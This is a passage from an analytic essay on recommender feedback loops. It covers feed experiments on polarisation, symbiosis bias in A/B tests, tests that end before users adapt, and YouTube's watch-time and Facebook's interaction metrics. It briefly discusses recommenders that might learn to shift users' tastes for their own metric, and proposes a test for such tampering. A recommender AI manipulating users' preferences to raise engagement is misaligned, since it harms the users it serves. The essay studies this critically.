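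On US politics, TikTok's feed gradually shifted towards videos that opposed the account's stance. This looks like the second phase of the strategy that the simulated recommender learned, but a simpler explanation, given in the audit, is that events in the country changed what people were posting. The audit also could not show whether such videos make later recommendations more successful, since that depends on how real viewers change.

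### Experiments on real feeds

Randomised experiments can measure changes in people, because they assign real users to different feeds and ask about their opinions afterwards.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | Six months, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations |
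| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Chronological to algorithmic feed on X | Seven weeks, 2023 | 1,206 | Political views became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | Algorithmic to chronological feed on X | Seven weeks, 2023 | 3,759 | No significant change in political views |

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and longest of these studies. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds, for example by moving up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or by adding news from a politically varied set of outlets. Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, it has risen in the United States by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades.

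The strategy from the simulation relied on opposing content making people more partisan. All five rankings in the experiment shifted polarisation downwards, though only two did so significantly on their own, and several showed people more material from outside their own camp. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Levy, in which subscribing to news from the other side slightly reduced polarisation. The simulated strategy looks doubtful for real recommenders, though they may have other ways to benefit from changing people.

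Under the new rankings, people spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit. If X's own algorithm had been very effective at steering people towards longer use, changing its rankings should have reduced their time there. The evidence covers only desktop computers, where people do a minority of their social media reading.

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their policy priorities and their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine more conservative, by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable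 effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse any of this, and the accounts people follow may explain why. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did. Users who switched to it were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept the accounts they had already followed, so its influence continued after they stopped using it.

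That could also explain why, in an earlier study during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. If the algorithm had already shaped whom people followed, removing it would not reveal its past effect. The explanation is uncertain even for X, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

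### Seven weeks of a loop that takes years

Short experiments capture less of a feed's effect on opinions that change slowly. Suppose the effect approaches its final size exponentially. If it gets halfway in a month, a seven-week experiment captures about two thirds of it and a six-month experiment captures nearly all of it. If it takes a year to get halfway, the seven-week experiment captures 9 percent and the six-month experiment 29 percent.

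For party loyalty and affective polarisation on X, the estimated effect of turning the algorithm on was −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.035. This is a precise null result for seven weeks, but if the effect took a year to reach half its eventual size, the result would still be compatible with an eventual effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Under the same assumption, the 0.12 shift in views on current issues would eventually exceed 1.3 standard deviations, which is hard to believe, so those views probably move faster. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, also suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that the effects were small but had appeared after just seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

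Stray and colleagues argue that their six-month study probably captured the full effect, because platforms find that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. But feelings about a political party may take longer to settle than habits of use. Comparing the effect at several dates would help show whether it was still growing.

A longer experiment of the same kind would still leave most of the system unchanged. A few thousand participants hardly affect the weights that a platform fits to everyone's clicks. Creators keep making what does well under the old ranking, and participants' friends still see the old feed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure these wider responses, and expect them to strengthen the benefit if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and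 Polarization* (2025) models an audience that changes along with the ranking, but its conclusion, stated in its title, depends on the model's assumptions about people.

One reading of the field evidence is that users' own demand explains most of what they see. The YouTube bots ended up with milder videos than the people they copied, and removing the algorithm did not change political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. A sceptic can reply that the algorithm had already shaped users' tastes and subscriptions before these studies began, and that the studies hold fixed the parts of the system through which a slow effect would build up. Users may also find it hard to get the recommender to show them what they want. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites reports from TikTok users that the "Not Interested" button does not stop unwanted videos.

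The demand reading is better supported for viewing on YouTube over days or weeks. The experiment on X is the strongest evidence against extending that reading to all platforms, and the available experiments are too short to settle what happens over years.

Even when the recommender is free to respond, it can be hard to tell whether users' tastes changed or the recommender learned more about them. In the campaign studied by Luo and colleagues, a short-video platform spent a week promoting clips, between 1 and 5 a.m., in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Luo and colleagues argue that these users had always liked celebrity videos, but that the recommender had shown them too few to detect this. A week of such videos might also have created some of the taste. To separate these explanations, the platform could repeat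 the campaign and exclude the reactions of half the participants to the clips from the recommender's data. Any lasting effect in that half would have to come mainly from a change in the users.

Proof that a recommender changed people would not show that it did so for its own benefit. X's algorithm might favour conservative posts because they attract clicks, or because of decisions by the company, without benefiting from any change in readers' opinions. To test for tampering, a company could train one recommender with credit for later sessions and another without it, and serve them to separate groups of users. It would be good evidence of tampering if the first recommender moved people further towards interests that are easy to satisfy, and stopped doing so once its training no longer rewarded later sessions. Each recommender would have to learn only from its own group, since shared data would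 let each benefit from changes the other had made.

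## A/B tests of recommenders that learn from each other's data

In an ordinary A/B test of recommenders, a company retrains both the current algorithm and the new one on the pooled reactions of both groups of users, then compares the groups as if each algorithm had run alone. That comparison would be safe if the algorithms barely changed during the test. But tests last from days to months, and many recommenders retrain daily or faster, so each algorithm has time to learn from the other's users.

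Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, express the problem with potential outcomes, the results that a user would produce under different conditions. Let *Y*(*z*, *d*) be a user's outcome, such as hours watched, where *z* is 1 for the new algorithm and 0 for the current one, and *d* is the data that the algorithm has learned from. If everyone used the new algorithm, the data would become *d*₁. If everyone used the current one, they would become *d*₀. A test produces a mixture, *d*ₘ. Averaged over users,

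effect of a launch = *Y*(1, *d*₁) − *Y*(0, *d*₀)

difference in the test = *Y*(1, *d*ₘ) − *Y*(0, *d*ₘ)

The test measures neither of the two outcomes in the first line, because each group's algorithm learns from both groups' data. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

### An algorithm that profits from another's exploration

Suppose viewers finish the best video a service has tried 50 percent of the time. One untried video would reach 70 percent, but untried videos average only 30 percent. An exploring algorithm gives a tenth of its recommendations to untried videos at random. It soon finds the 70 percent video and recommends it in the other nine-tenths, for a completion rate of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 percent. A greedy algorithm always recommends the video with the best record so far, so on its own it never finds the 70 percent video.

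| | Explorer | Greedy | Greedy minus explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm runs alone | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| A/B test with pooled data | 66% | 70% | +4 points |

In the test, the greedy algorithm learns about the hit from the explorer's users, so it doesn't have to lower its own completion rate by searching for it. The company launches the greedy algorithm and stops running the explorer. Completion stays high while the known hits remain popular, then falls towards 50 percent as they age.

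Pooled data don't always reverse the result. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options whose average rewards they have to learn. The test picks the wrong algorithm when the worse one explores too little, because the competitor's data make up for this during the test. It picks the right one when the worse algorithm explores too much, because that algorithm keeps wasting recommendations whatever data it has. In the example, an algorithm that gave 30 percent of its recommendations to random untried videos would reach 58 percent both alone and in a test, and would lose to the first explorer either way.

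Li and colleagues proved this for several standard algorithms. They measured performance by loss, the total reward missed by not always choosing the best option. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with a standard exploring algorithm, its expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the explorer's loss keeps growing. A longer test therefore doesn't correct the mistake. The proofs assume that everyone has the same tastes and that the options never change, so they are a guide to the direction of the error on a real service, but not its size.

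They also propose a warning sign. Companies often raise a new algorithm's share of users in steps, and if the overall average falls as the apparent winner's share rises, the winner may have depended on data from the other's exploration. The warning can come late, though. Suppose that the service in the example makes 100,000 recommendations a week and needs 1,000 random trials to find each week's hit. Overall completion rises from 66.4 percent with the greedy algorithm on 10 percent of traffic to 68 percent at half and 69.6 percent at 90 percent. At 95 percent of traffic there are too few trials, and completion drops to about 50 percent. A company that checked only up to an even split would miss the problem.

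A company that launches the winners of such tests year after year selects for algorithms that explore less than their competitors. Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues proposed for hidden incentives, likewise gives the benefit of one agent's investment to another. The investment in their case was an unwanted influence on the environment, whereas here it is the search for good new videos, which the company wants.

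### Evidence from a test across countries

Brennan and colleagues looked for symbiosis bias in a live test on a recommender with millions of users. The new algorithm recommended recently published content more often. The company assigned whole countries to one algorithm or the other, because people in the same country tend to watch similar things. But some tastes cross borders, so the researchers estimated how much each country's users engaged with the same content as users in the countries that had the new algorithm.

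During the test, users in the control countries, which kept the old algorithm, engaged more with recently published content where overlap was greater. In the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. Brennan and colleagues propose that treated users reacted to new content, and that the old algorithm learned from the shared training data which of it was good and began recommending it to similar users in the control countries. If so, the test understated how much the new algorithm raised engagement with new content, because engagement had risen in the control group too.

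The size of the bias is unknown. Brennan and colleagues give no numerical estimate, only a graph of each country's change from before the test, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The graph is scaled so that the average treated outcome is 1, and it leaves out small countries. They acknowledge that such a before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof. Countries that share a lot of content with others might have been turning to newer material anyway, and people pass videos to friends abroad. Because chance decided which countries got the new algorithm, it would be useful to check whether overlap with treated countries predicts the change better than overlap with other control countries.

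### What it costs to keep the algorithms apart

The most direct remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data. Each then learns from fewer users than it would after a launch, and having less data may hurt one algorithm more than the other. In a simple model that Brennan and colleagues use, where each algorithm's data help both algorithms equally, an even split of the data halves the bias but doesn't remove it. Uneven groups make the problem worse, because an algorithm with 5 percent of users has a nineteenth of its competitor's data. A company can avoid this imbalance by comparing two equally small groups and excluding everyone else from the analysis, but both algorithms then have little data. Li and colleagues add that a company would have to train and store separate networks for each of its many simultaneous tests.

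Assigning whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to each algorithm keeps all the data in use. The remaining bias comes from what the algorithms learn across cluster boundaries. In the same model, clustering beats an even split of the data if less than half of the learning between users crosses those boundaries. But clustering makes the results less precise, because a few hundred clusters contain far less independent evidence than millions of users. By Brennan and colleagues' rough rule, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster. With a million users in 100 equal clusters, it would be 100 times as large as if users were assigned individually, although this overestimates the error if people in the same cluster behave quite differently.

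A company can also divide the items. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes tests in which, for example, 5 percent of users explore their own 5 percent of the catalogue. This design can measure whether more items reach an audience. An ordinary test cannot, because both groups' clicks go to the same items. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a test of an exploring algorithm with 6 percent of users and one tenth of a collection of recent videos. More videos reached an audience, and overall engagement fell by 0.05 percent. A test that divided only the users would have shown only the fall in engagement. However, everyone in a test that divides the items has a smaller catalogue, which puts an algorithm that is good at finding rare items at a disadvantage.

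Brennan and colleagues compared these three designs with 100 simulated users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, pooled data overstated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three designs reduced this bias. In the main comparison, dividing both users and items reduced it most and clustering reduced it least. However, clustering was the only design that did not introduce a new error in the opposite direction, caused by having too little data or too few items.

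Another approach keeps the pooled data but changes how much each example counts. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2024) trains a separate model to estimate from an example's features the probability that it came from the treatment group. The treatment algorithm then weights the example by that probability divided by the treatment group's share of users. The control algorithm does the same with its own group's probability and share.

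For example, suppose two groups of equal size watch equal numbers of videos, and long videos make up 60 percent of viewing in the treatment group and 20 percent in the control group. Long videos then make up 40 percent of the pooled data, and a view of a long video has a 75 percent chance of coming from the treatment group. The treatment algorithm gives each of these views a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which restores the 60 percent, and the control algorithm gives each a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which restores the 20 percent. The method would also stop the greedy algorithm from learning about the hit, because its own users never see untried videos, so those examples get zero weight. But the method depends on accurate probabilities, and a large recommender may have to estimate them from billions of features. Si tested it only in simulations.

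*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler filter on a live advertising system. For each request from a website, the system picks an advert and bids for the space, and it learns from the result only if it wins. The filter keeps an example from the competing model only if the model in training would have ranked the same advert highly and bid nearly as much or more. With 30 candidate adverts and a ranking tolerance of 0.1, the advert must be among the model's top three. In the live test, filtered training kept business measures such as the click rate closer to those of a model without interference than full sharing or full separation did. The best tolerances differed between settings, so a company would have to search again for each new system.

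Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that small tests favour an established algorithm, because most of the data and most creators have adapted to it. None of the designs above fully solves this problem. At the games platform Roblox, a new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but analyses after each phase found a gain. Creators may have waited to redesign their thumbnails until many people saw the new format. Several changes to ranking also did better after launch than in tests. Companies should usually expect launched changes to do worse than in tests, because they choose the changes with the best test results, which are partly due to luck. However, the evidence is thin, because Zheng and Zhao give no figures and other things may have changed after the launches.

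### Tests that end before users adapt

Even an algorithm with its own data can look better in a test than it will a year later, because users are still adjusting. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this adjustment for search advertisements. People gradually learn to ignore adverts if the ones they see are poor, and become more willing to click if they are good. Running a test for longer does not isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of the changed adverts also varies over time, for instance with the season, and that variation can be larger than the effect of the learning.

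Google's solution was to show the same adverts to people with different histories. One group sees the changed adverts throughout the study. A second group, newly drawn each day from people who normally see the old adverts, sees the changed ones for that day only. Both groups see the same version on any given day, so any difference in how often they click must come from what the first group has learned. For ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts, people's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at a similar speed each time.

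These studies usually ran for about three months. On phones, the learning was strong enough that Google cut the number of adverts by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

A company that relied on one-week tests could easily have done the opposite. In the earlier radio example, *u* adverts an hour eventually lead to 10 − 2*u* hours of listening a week. Suppose the station launches every change that raises the number of adverts people hear during a one-week test.

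| Adverts per hour | Heard per week before the test | Heard per week during the test | Heard per week once listeners adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.5 | 12 | 14 (+17%) | 10.5 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 10.5 | 12 (+14%) | 8 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 8 | 9 (+12.5%) | 4.5 |

All three tests succeed, but the three launches together cut the number of adverts heard by more than 60 percent. None of the tests detects this loss, because each starts from the reduced listening that the previous launch caused. The station could detect it by keeping a small group of listeners on three adverts an hour throughout.

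Some long exposures have no visible effect. Facebook showed a random group of users no adverts in their feeds for nine years. In a sample of 53,083 users, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, found no significant difference in how much users with and without adverts valued the service. The sample consists of Facebook users, so it may miss people who had left because of adverts. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same problem with company metrics, where clicks per active user can hold steady while total clicks fall because there are fewer users.

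Effects rarely change sign over time, and Sigerson and colleagues report that Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. But the exceptions are concentrated in changes to the quality of content. Among the long experiments that Sigerson and colleagues collected are these:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
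|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking | After a month, impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity down |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time up |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | After a year, time spent up |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

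In each of the first three cases, a company that relied on the early result would have chosen the lower-quality option. Rare mistakes matter more when they are all in the same direction, because they add up instead of cancelling out. If five launches a year each lowered long-run use by 0.3 percent, the service would lose about 1.5 percent of its use a year, even if almost all of its launch decisions were right.

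### What repeated short tests select for

A company that ends its tests before users adapt selects the versions that work best with users' existing habits. It tends to favour more adverts, more notifications and more eye-catching content, because people respond to these immediately and lose patience later. OpenAI, for example, launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after favourable tests and soon withdrew it. Multi-year targets give managers a reason to care about the later losses, but a two-week test still does not show those losses.

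Google predicted the slow effect from things it could measure quickly. Hohnhold and colleagues used the long studies to model how the quality of adverts changes people's later willingness to click, and Google includes the model's predictions in the measure it uses to judge new tests. This is in effect a reduced model of the users, which replaces their response today with their predicted settled response. The model had few data points because each required a study of about three months, and it did not cover changes to page design, whose effects were much harder to predict.

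A prediction of this kind can also fail once a company starts to optimise the early measure. A workshop participant in Sigerson and colleagues' study gave the example of a team that finds engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. The team could then send everyone a notification every 7 days, which would raise the early figure without the lasting interest that used to go with it.

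Better measurement of slow effects also changes what the organisational loop can pursue. The radio manager who runs one-week tests adds adverts whether or not listeners will later adapt, so the lost listening is a by-product. A manager who measures how much people listen once they have adapted would choose fewer adverts, but would choose more if listeners did not adapt, so their adaptation affects the decision. At Google, measuring the long-term response favoured showing fewer adverts. On a service where people watch more after their tastes have changed, the same kind of measurement would reveal an incentive to change their tastes.

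## Company targets at YouTube and Facebook

A company can use a test result to decide a launch only after choosing which measure to improve. Outsiders seldom see how companies make that choice or what follows from it. YouTube and Facebook are exceptions because YouTube's managers told their story in a book, a Facebook employee disclosed many internal documents, and court trials in 2026 revealed more.

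### From views to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's recommendation team cared most about views, the number of times people started a video. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over search and recommendations that year, explains the problem with counting views on YouTube's blog. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on four promising titles and finds only fans talking about the match. If the fifth video has the highlights, YouTube has counted five views, whereas a good recommendation would have produced one. Uploaders exploited the same weakness. WNYC Studios' *YouTube's reply reply girls and other irrelevant videos* covers the "Reply Girls", who gamed the recommendations, and Goodrow's remedy, which was to count how long people watched.

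Goodrow proposed optimising for watch time in a September 2011 email to YouTube's leaders with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". *Measure What Matters* (Doerr, 2018) includes his account. He asked colleagues to imagine two videos about tying a bow tie. One teaches it in a minute. The other lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but the viewer might not learn anything. He wanted to rank the second one first because he thought people who watch for longer are happier. Engineers from Google Search thought this was absurd, and it took him six months to win the argument. On 15 March 2012 YouTube launched a recommender optimised for watch time.

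Views dropped by about 20 percent, within a single day according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Goodrow also expected revenue to fall at first, because YouTube showed adverts only before videos, so fewer starts meant fewer adverts. A company trying to maximise views or that quarter's revenue would not have made the switch, but one seeking long-term revenue could have. Goodrow argued that more viewing would attract advertising, which would encourage more creators, who would bring in more viewers.

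### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, YouTube's managers set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. This was ten times the existing figure, so watch time had to grow by an average of 78 percent a year. Managers told employees that the target mattered more than revenue and would guide every major decision, according to The Information.

This is a feedback loop because people reacted when growth fell short. By February 2014, when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive, YouTube was well behind its target. Goodrow warned her in one of their first meetings, and she kept the target and the server capacity reserved for it. At the weekly staff meeting, staff saw his name beside the goal, with a coloured bar for progress. When growth lagged again in July 2016, he asked his team to think about reordering its projects to speed up growth.

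The managers also had several ways to close a gap between watch time and the target. Their plan covered search, the main app, television sets, children's viewing, gaming and virtual reality. Wojcicki treated total watch time as the number of daily viewers multiplied by the time each one spent, and saw more room for growth in finding new viewers than in "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube".

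Much of the work was very small improvements. In 2016 the engineers looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2 percent to watch time, and found about 150. If each added 0.2 percent and the gains compounded, watch time would rise by about 35 percent (1.002¹⁵⁰). Two years at that rate would give 82 percent, which is close to the growth YouTube needed in one average year, so a year of these changes could account for roughly half of that growth. The true figure may be higher, because some changes probably added more than 0.2 percent, or lower, because winning test results are partly luck. If only half of each gain was real, the total would be 16 percent.

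Only a very large service can select improvements this small. If the standard deviation of watch time across users equals the average, a test needs about 4 million users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.2 percent difference.

The recommender could have been myopic, with no plan for any of this, because people kept whichever changes raised the total. Side effects can build up in the same way. If each change also made the average recommended video 0.2 percent more sensational, by a measure nobody tracked, 150 changes would make it 35 percent more sensational.

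### Changes that cost watch time

YouTube did give up some viewing on purpose. In 2015 it began to demote tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on the stove. The change lowered watch time by half a percent at first but had raised it after three months, and Goodrow says in the book that YouTube stood by it despite the early loss. In his later blog post, he mentions a gain of 0.5 percent over two and a half months but not the early loss. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives a margin of error, so the size of the later gain is uncertain.

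The decision is good evidence that managers were not simply maximising watch time, because they kept to it despite an early loss as large as the gain from two or three of the small improvements. Still, the target made such decisions harder. Once it was in place, YouTube made no change without measuring the effect on watch time, and anyone who wanted a change that would reduce watch time first had to estimate the loss and win agreement inside the company.

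Most of these details come from the two executives who led the effort, in a book that recommends ambitious goals. They had reasons to make the target look both decisive and responsible, but its date and size are well supported. YouTube announced in Goodrow's post *You know what's cool?* that viewing had reached a billion hours a day in 2016.

Goodrow saw the figure on a Monday that autumn, ahead of the deadline. The next day he did not check the graph, for the first time in more than three years. In this respect YouTube resembled Ashby's homeostat, which stops searching once its magnets are within bounds.

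### The search for a better measure

By then YouTube had begun to use other measures in its recommendations too. It asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer such surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings, and checked the predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data.

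*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the company had two more internal metrics by 2019. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", and YouTube had not yet decided how to define it. Both affected recommendations, search results, advertising and creators' pay. YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

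Ratings are also flawed, because the people who watch a channel mostly like it. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed to a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Goodrow concedes in his post that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore lets human judgment override the viewing figures for such material. Goodrow explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people first decide which videos are misinformation or close to breaking the rules, and a model then extends their decisions to the whole catalogue.

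After YouTube began demoting these "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 percent less time watching recommended ones from channels they did not subscribe to. This is weaker evidence of a sacrifice than the tabloid decision, because by Goodrow's account borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, and many advertisers avoid them.

### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook changed its measure of success because comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017 and users' original posts had been declining for years. Metz, at CNN Business, reports that the company drew up a plan in December 2017 to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and launched it early in 2018.

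Facebook's analysts never worked out why people were interacting less. They suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out posts from friends. In a May 2018 presentation, quoted by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an employee suggested that ranking itself was partly responsible. The employee argued that a good ranking algorithm hides posts from people you have little in common with, so accepting them as friends has almost no downside. Lists of friends then fill up with acquaintances, and people share fewer personal things. Other employees disagreed, and the argument is hard to test because it concerns habits that form over years.

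*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the internal documents, gives the points that Facebook assigned to each kind of interaction.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, 34 significant comments outweighed 1,000 likes. The formula gave an angry comment as many points as a kind one. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the shares and comments had counted as significant,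 they would have earned the same number of points as 870,000 likes.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. They did, but tests in August 2018 also found that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. The company had been more worried about those two measures than about time spent.

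### Publishers and parties learn the formula

The new ranking reduced traffic to many publishers. From the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 12 percent at ABC News, 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 46 percent at Breitbart and 53 percent at the local news site Topix. Publishers could regain some of it by making posts that people would argue about. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts spread while articles on self-care and animals did not, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

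Political parties adapted too. In a report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

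Peretti had a commercial interest in blaming the algorithm, and a party that attacks its opponents may want an excuse. But the complaints came from several countries, and the people making them admitted to behaviour that reflected badly on them. Outside statistics are weaker evidence. A security firm counted 43 percent more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017, before the ranking change and during the conflict over Catalan independence. Nieman Lab describes figures that the tracking company NewsWhip collected about 14 months after the change, in which divisive topics had risen and the angry reaction dominated many pages, but it adds that the same material might have risen without the change.

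An ordinary A/B test would have missed most of this adaptation. Facebook can show two groups of users different rankings, but a party writes one set of posts for both and has little reason to change them until the new ranking reaches most of its audience.

### What the staff found and what Facebook changed

In surveys during the summer of 2018, many Facebook users said that their feeds had got worse. Posts shared by close friends were more trustworthy and meaningful to people, but the company's analysts concluded that the harm from the weight on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit. Misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

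They traced part of the problem to a component called downstream MSI, which raised a post's position if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. This increases the loop gain, because a post likely to spread gets more exposure and so spreads further, and publishers who notice then make more posts of that kind.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. About a year later Facebook removed the downstream component for civic and health posts, after tests showed this reduced false content. When the team asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal. In August 2021 Facebook said it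 was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

From 2017, Facebook weighted every emoji reaction as five likes. It cut the angry reaction to four in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, and by 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* adds that managers abandoned a broader cut at the last moment in 2019 and reduced reactions to one and a half likes in 2020. Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, Nieman Lab (2021) reports, and engagement did not change, according to a summary of the Washington Post's reporting, *Facebook prioritized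 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

Another correction failed because halving a very high score still leaves it high. When Facebook's software judged a post to be harmful, it could halve the post's score. This was enough to push most posts far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and it takes about 20 halvings to bring a billion down to a thousand. The penalty therefore had the least effect on the posts that had spread most.

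### Who adapted to whom

Each group in these two histories was responding to another, at very different speeds.

| Who adapted | To what | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's leaders | Views that left people disappointed | Six months from proposal to launch |
| YouTube's engineers | The gap to a billion hours | About three small improvements a week in 2016 |
| YouTube's viewers | Fewer tabloid videos | Between three weeks and three months |
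| Facebook's leaders | Falling comments and reshares | Weeks to choose a new metric |
| Publishers and parties | The new metric | At most 9 to 15 months |
| Facebook's leaders | Staff proposals on reshares | About one year for civic and health posts, over two for wider tests |

Whether an analyst can treat YouTube's viewers as settled depends on which part of the organisational loop is being studied. The reduced model is reasonable for the billion-hour target, because four years is long compared with three months, but it fits the individual launches poorly. If viewers take a month to show half of their response to a change, as on social media, then at any moment in 2016 they had shown less than half of their response to about a dozen of the latest improvements. Each new test therefore began with people who were still adjusting to earlier changes. Goodrow's graph of total watch time would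 eventually have included any delayed losses, but it could not have shown which launch caused them.

Facebook's case is closer to that of the bank that waited for its borrowers to settle. Facebook was the slower side, because it left its formula largely unchanged for long enough that publishers could learn it. Being slower can help a company that anticipates the response, but Facebook apparently did not anticipate it. James Barnes, a former employee, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. To choose good weights, Facebook needed to know what publishers would post once they had learned them, but it chose the weights largely to fix what people were doing in 2017.

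### When one route closed

We can better judge whether these systems pursued a goal by looking at what happened after someone blocked one way of raising the metric.

The tabloid decision at YouTube looks like such a case because watch time fell and then recovered. But if Goodrow is right that viewers went on to find more satisfying videos, tabloid videos had been reducing watch time in the long run, and removing them would have led to the recovery without any new route. The engineers' other work probably didn't cause the recovery either, if YouTube compared these viewers with others who got the same improvements but still saw the tabloid videos.

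Better evidence comes from 2014 and 2016, when growth fell short of the target for reasons that included the summer weather, and managers responded by looking for other sources of watch time. The goal also survived a change of chief executive, although Goodrow thinks it would have failed if Wojcicki had added three other goals of equal priority. From 2012 to 2016, YouTube's loops therefore came close to system-level goal-seeking, with people finding new ways to reach the goal. This doesn't fully demonstrate it, because no one removed a major source of viewing and observed the company's response.

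Fans of the conspiracy videos that YouTube demoted in 2019 could have made up for the lost recommendations by sharing links, but they didn't. *YouTube recommendations and effects on sharing across online social platforms* examined the eight months around YouTube's announcement of the change and found that sharing of the demoted videos on Twitter and Reddit also fell.

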